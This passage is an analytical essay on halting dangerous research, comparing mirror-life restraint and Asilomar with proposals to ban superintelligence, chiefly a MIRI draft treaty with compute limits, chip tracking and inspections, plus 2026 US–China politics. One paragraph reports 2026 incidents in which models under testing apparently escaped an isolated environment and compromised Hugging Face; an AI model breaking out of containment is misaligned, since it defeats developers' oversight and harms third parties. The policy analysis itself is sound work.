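Some biologists thought the warning was premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared a ban to outlawing the transistor to prevent the cybercrime that came decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China is a leader in making large mirror molecules, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could block useful research.

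Few scientists want to build a mirror bacterium, let alone release one, but they disagree about how early research should stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the mirror-image form of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could produce mirror medicines cheaply, but it would also be a major step toward a mirror cell. Stopping before anyone builds one would leave a wide margin of safety but sacrifice more of the benefits. Stopping later would preserve the medicines, but anyone who then decided to make a mirror cell would have less work left to do.

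Scientists discussed where to set limits on mirror-life research at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life, and the British government's science office published an assessment. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the international community still had no plan to deal with the risk. None of these statements binds a government. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it would not clearly forbid making them out of scientific curiosity.

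### The comparison with Asilomar

Biologists had called a halt to their own work once before, in July 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They were afraid of accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. Scientists around the world largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers proved smaller than feared.

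The pause before Asilomar lasted about seven months, and nearly everyone involved expected to resume the work. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" calls on scientists to give up creating mirror bacteria for good unless strong new evidence shows it to be safe. Biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA after many cautious experiments had gone well, but they may not be able to learn about mirror bacteria this way, because even the first experiment with a living one might be too dangerous.

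The newer restraint is easier in another respect. In 1975 many laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and careers and discoveries depended on them. Very few laboratories have the skills to work toward a mirror cell, and those few depend on grants, so a funder can stop most of them by refusing to fund the work, without any inspectors. Scientists who ignored the warning would mainly risk losing money and reputation, which matter a great deal to those at universities.

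They matter much less to a government working in secret. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting at about the time their government was setting up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to develop weapons. A state has less reason to want mirror bacteria, since it could not protect its own people or crops from them, but it might misjudge the danger or want to study what a rival could do. Falling costs also threaten the arrangement. Funders can hold back a project that needs many specialists and a large budget, but they will have much less control if better tools eventually let a small private laboratory do the same work.

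## Proposals to halt the development of superintelligence

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. As with mirror bacteria, some people want to prevent anyone from building one because even the first might be too dangerous to learn from. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

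The statement did not explain how a ban would work. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offered a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned about advanced AI.

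Scher and colleagues propose a halt mainly because AI models are trained rather than written line by line by engineers. Training automatically adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody understands the result well enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation. They think a superintelligence made this way would plausibly cause human extinction, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task.

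Several incidents in 2026 have made loss of control less hypothetical. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins. These cases show that developers can fail to confine a model they are testing, but they are weaker evidence that a more capable model would try to take power.

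### A council of two

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their draft therefore starts with the United States and China as the first members of an Executive Council. The Council would set policy and the budget and could act only by consensus, so each country would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and update definitions. In an emergency, the director-general could change the main limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

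Other countries could join the treaty but would have little say, since Council members could amend it by agreeing among themselves and the rest could only send recommendations. India's objection to the NPT applies here too, since the draft would initially privilege two countries. Scher and colleagues answer that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can act quickly. They leave open which countries might join the Council later.

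The main limits apply to training, whose scale is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the computers perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
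| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The rule for medium-sized runs is a kind of concurrent authority, because either country's inspectors could stop a run anywhere in the coalition.

The draft proposes a stricter freeze than stopping at the current scale of training. By 2025, companies had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because they wanted a margin for better training methods.

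### What sixteen chips can do

The draft would let anyone keep computing power equal to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

A small hidden cluster of 16 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum in the common 16-bit number format, which gives the cluster a total of 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

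Scher and colleagues make a less comfortable assumption, that the chips use a faster 8-bit format and run at half their maximum speed. Sixteen chips then need 7.3 days and two years. On the same assumption, larger clusters are much faster:

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities expect to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
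| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Second year |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. By this timetable, they would miss the deadline for the smallest clusters.

The table also suggests that there would be little warning if the United States or China openly broke the treaty. Monitored data centers would stay on national territory, mostly in private hands, so a government that expelled the inspectors would have the chips at once. With 100,000 of them, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about twelve days. The planners of 1946 hoped for a year of warning. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need, so the warning time might be much longer than twelve days.

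Scher and colleagues recognize this weakness. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But that would also end most of today's AI services, so Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips and monitoring them.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

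To find existing chips, governments would combine mandatory reports with sales records, interviews, electricity data and satellite images. They might also pay owners to hand chips over. Intelligence services could probably detect a cluster of 10,000 chips, but 16 chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car, which is too little to detect from orbit. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records have large gaps.

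As with fissile material, a small error in the inventory could matter. A country that hid 1 percent of its million chips could use those 10,000 to do a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. The chips would have to work together, though, and current methods make that much easier in one large building than in hundreds of basements. The inventory problem should also shrink with time, because AI chips usually have a working life of only a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. A hidden stock of chips therefore loses most of its value if inspectors control new production.

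At declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so slow cables between them would let people use AI but make it hard to train. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace some of these inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

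An agreement could give foreign inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence data centers. Neither government would sign without some such concession, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so in those data centers.

Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Council would have to approve each request by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. This is much weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. To monitor these two countries, which matter most, the draft relies on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum, and on each country spying on the other.

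### When training gets cheaper

The limits on chips and training become less effective if people learn to train the same model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued after the treaty took effect, sixteen hidden chips could soon train a model that would have taken 10^24 FLOP at the start, assuming the slower speed from the first example.

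| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same model | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |

The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but after four years about a fifth of one H100 would do the work that sixteen did at the start. That is roughly the computing power of one or two good home computers, so governments would have to monitor ordinary households or give up enforcing the limits. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

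The draft restricts research as well as chips. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or enable training across many scattered sites. The technical body would allow some of this under supervision and ban the rest. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal. No member could fund, teach or publish banned research, or let anyone on its territory do it.

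Verifying compliance would require monitoring researchers. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, and Scher and colleagues think a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and serve as auditors inside some organizations. An international center set up in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and a similar program might help AI researchers who lost their jobs.

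This is the hardest part of the draft to verify. Inspectors would find very little evidence of a few people developing an idea on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that small groups might escape notice. As with mirror bacteria, a ban would probably restrain most scientists but not a secret government program.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in July, in the proceedings of an AI safety conference. In the abstract, they still believe the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today," but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. MIRI's summary, from May 2026, gives the same limits as the original draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that after a year of progress, a permitted run could achieve what previously required three times as much computing, so keeping the limits unchanged has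 already used up part of the safety margin.

AI's growing role in research is a more serious difficulty. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models would bring superintelligence much closer. That judgment has dated quickly, since AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. If finished models can find better training methods, inspectors also have to know what those models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than spotting a training run. It is uncertain how much AI will speed up the discovery of such methods, but the claim that the draft would be technically sufficient is harder to defend in December 2026 than when they made it.

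### Outsiders, violators and countries that leave

The treaty would bar members from selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. If a nonmember tried to develop superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with what the draft calls "Protective Actions." These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Members could use the same measures against a member that cheated.

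Any member could take such action on its own if it had "credible evidence," and the others would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack only afterward. The draft limits the purpose of an attack and forbids annexing territory, but a government that wanted to cripple a rival's economy could easily deem its evidence credible. If the United States or China carried out the attack, it could veto any finding against itself.

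Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes stopped enrichment but left inspectors unable to account for the uranium. Bombing a data center would destroy chips, but not copies of a model stored elsewhere or what the researchers had learned. It might also start a nuclear war if the target were a nuclear power. The draft could probably restrain a small country, but neither the United States nor China could be forced to comply, which is also the weakness of Schell's plan.

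The draft treaty would let a member withdraw on twelve months' notice, and its wording about "extraordinary events" is almost the same as the NPT's. But the member would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain a possible target afterward. These terms are much stricter than those of Deudney's nuclear union, in which a departing member would keep its virtual arsenal.

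A great power might refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They also mention putting important data centers in third countries, where the host government could confiscate them.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Some people who fear superintelligence would rather have a single international project build advanced AI slowly than have nobody build it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one highly secure facility that would be the only place allowed to train advanced models. Everyone else would have to keep their training runs below a compute limit, and the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. Cloud-computing companies, which rent out most of the necessary chips, would enforce the limit under national laws.

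The consortium would start by trying to match the abilities of existing models with designs it could prove safe. It would build more capable models only after succeeding at this, and it would stop whenever it could not show that the next step was safe. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap on computing, so that its researchers would not have to race anyone.

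The AI proposal closest to the common ownership of atomic energy proposed in 1946 would let only an international body do the dangerous work and impose a freeze on everyone else. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead let companies keep their chips if they accept inspectors. The first plan could still follow the second, since the draft lists an internationally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt.

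A single laboratory would lack the balance between host countries that the planners of 1946 relied on to deter seizure. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, but a small country could not defend the laboratory against a large one. A thief might not need to seize the building, since a finished model is a set of files and can be copied in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore isolate the laboratory from the internet, vet its staff and divide up their work.

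The proposal has other drawbacks, which its proponents acknowledge. Safety research might go more slowly in one secretive institution than in many competing ones, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Letting more countries take part would make leaks more likely. They also set aside whether governments would agree to any of this. People who think that no one can yet build superintelligence safely could object that even a well-run monopoly is a way of building it. One practical advantage over a complete halt is that a monopoly gives the best researchers somewhere legal to work.

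### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival become able to dominate it, and that if each side expects this, neither has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

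"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A government could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then destroy data centers if those failed. To keep this from escalating into a wider war, the paper recommends that rivals make clear in advance what would provoke an attack and build large data centers far from cities.

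Another proposal is for states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening each other's data centers. It involves neither common ownership nor a freeze. It is not a restraint regime, because states would not have to agree on any limit, and AI development could continue as long as no state seemed to be seeking dominance. Its main advantage is that it needs no treaty. The threat is already somewhat credible because data centers are large, fragile and full of equipment that is hard to replace.

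Sabotage works only if a government knows when to use it. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of responding to an attack that everyone would notice. A state considering sabotage would instead have to notice that a rival's research was about to succeed, and the decisive work might look like any other activity in a data center. The state risks attacking a nuclear power over a false alarm if it acts too early, but it may be too late if it waits for better evidence. A rival that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its projects or put them underground, which makes both mistakes more likely.

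The draft treaty depends on a similar threat, since Protective Actions are its last resort against cheating. It adds a common definition of cheating and a way to check for it. These should make an attack on a compliant country less likely, but they would not make it any safer to attack a great power that cheats.

### What a halt would cost

A halt would delay or prevent the benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models running and encourage AI for particular tasks, but they acknowledge that these would not provide all the same benefits. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far higher than people accept from any other technology. This argument is strong if the chance is that high and a halt would reduce it considerably. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or expects the treaty to fail within a few years, could reasonably conclude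 that the benefits are not worth giving up.

A halt would also require a good deal of surveillance. Governments would track chips, interview scientists and forbid them to publish certain ideas, and some governments would use these powers against people they disliked. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence might hold more power than any government in history. They estimate that between one and ten people could have that control. This is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does little for a researcher in an authoritarian country who would face the surveillance now. The draft's safeguards, such as limiting inspectors' authority and keeping their work transparent, are still vague.

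The treaty would last indefinitely, and according to the proposal, the halt might need to continue for decades. The proposal suggests lifting it once researchers have a several-year record of solving AI safety problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Either Council member could veto a change, so the more cautious of the two would decide. A halt could persist, as research on smallpox virus has, because someone can always argue for one more experiment.

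An open-ended halt has an advantage over one with a fixed end date. If everyone knew the ban would end in 2035, companies and armies would spend the years before then preparing to race.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

MIRI writes that the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem," and points to the nuclear treaties. In the full draft, which is more careful, Scher and colleagues say that precedents show governments can adopt such measures but do not show that the measures would work for AI.

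The nuclear comparison works best for materials. Like fissile material, advanced chips are scarce, expensive, necessary and made in few places, so inspectors have something physical to count. AI itself would be a poor candidate for arms control by the two tests that Vaynman and Volpe apply, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used in much of the economy. Focusing on chips avoids part of that problem.

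Once someone has the chips, AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in almost every respect. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at anything like that rate. Unlike a bomb, a trained model can be copied in minutes, and developers have already released the files of many advanced models for anyone to download. AI chips also do useful work for millions of people, whereas a uranium enrichment plant serves a few customers, so controls on chips would meet far more opposition.

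Officials disagree about whether a superintelligence would kill its owner or make its owner supreme, and nobody has seen one. Governments agree about what a nuclear weapon does, yet the Baruch Plan failed even though the United States presented it in 1946, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

This disagreement matters more than any detail of inspection. If leaders believed that a superintelligence would destroy the country that built it, they would have no more reason to cheat than to release mirror bacteria. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the gain from successful cheating would then be negative, so an agreement would hold even with poor inspection. If leaders believed they could control a superintelligence, the gain would be enormous, and almost no level of inspection would be enough. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory. Their treaty would be fairly safe among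 governments that agreed, but very fragile otherwise.

### The politics in December 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress to halt the development of superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide.

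The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The draft treaty uses the word only for an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The bill's threshold is so much lower that companies and regulators could argue over whether some existing models already meet it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has not become law. Sanders called for a ban again in a Senate speech in early December.

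On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. "We could lose control of the future to AI," said Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised that his company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new release safe, as quoted in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He wanted common testing standards and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, far less than a halt. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, opposed both a pause and any new global governance structure. China's ambassador promoted models that anyone can download, according to Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*. That policy would be hard to combine with a halt, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

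The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors," according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their next summit, in Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue's first session had taken place by then, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

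Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024 about the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

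Some of this resembles the early steps MIRI suggests toward a treaty, such as joint promises about the use of AI and secure channels between officials. In later steps, the two countries would tell each other about large training runs and test ways to verify limits on them. Neither country has announced anything like these later steps. The talks so far concern accidents, misuse and military command, and a country can cooperate on all three while building more capable AI as fast as it can.

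The American and Chinese governments use the word "superintelligence" differently from the people who want to ban it. Trump calls all AI "superintelligence," and the White House said that Xi had agreed to adopt the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research center, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

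Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible, and that governments should have a draft ready. Preparing one takes little effort, and work on tracking chips would be useful under several policies. But a detailed design was not enough to secure an agreement in 1946, and a crisis in AI might also convince each side that it must reach superintelligence first. Trump and Xi have not resolved their dispute over chips. They expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
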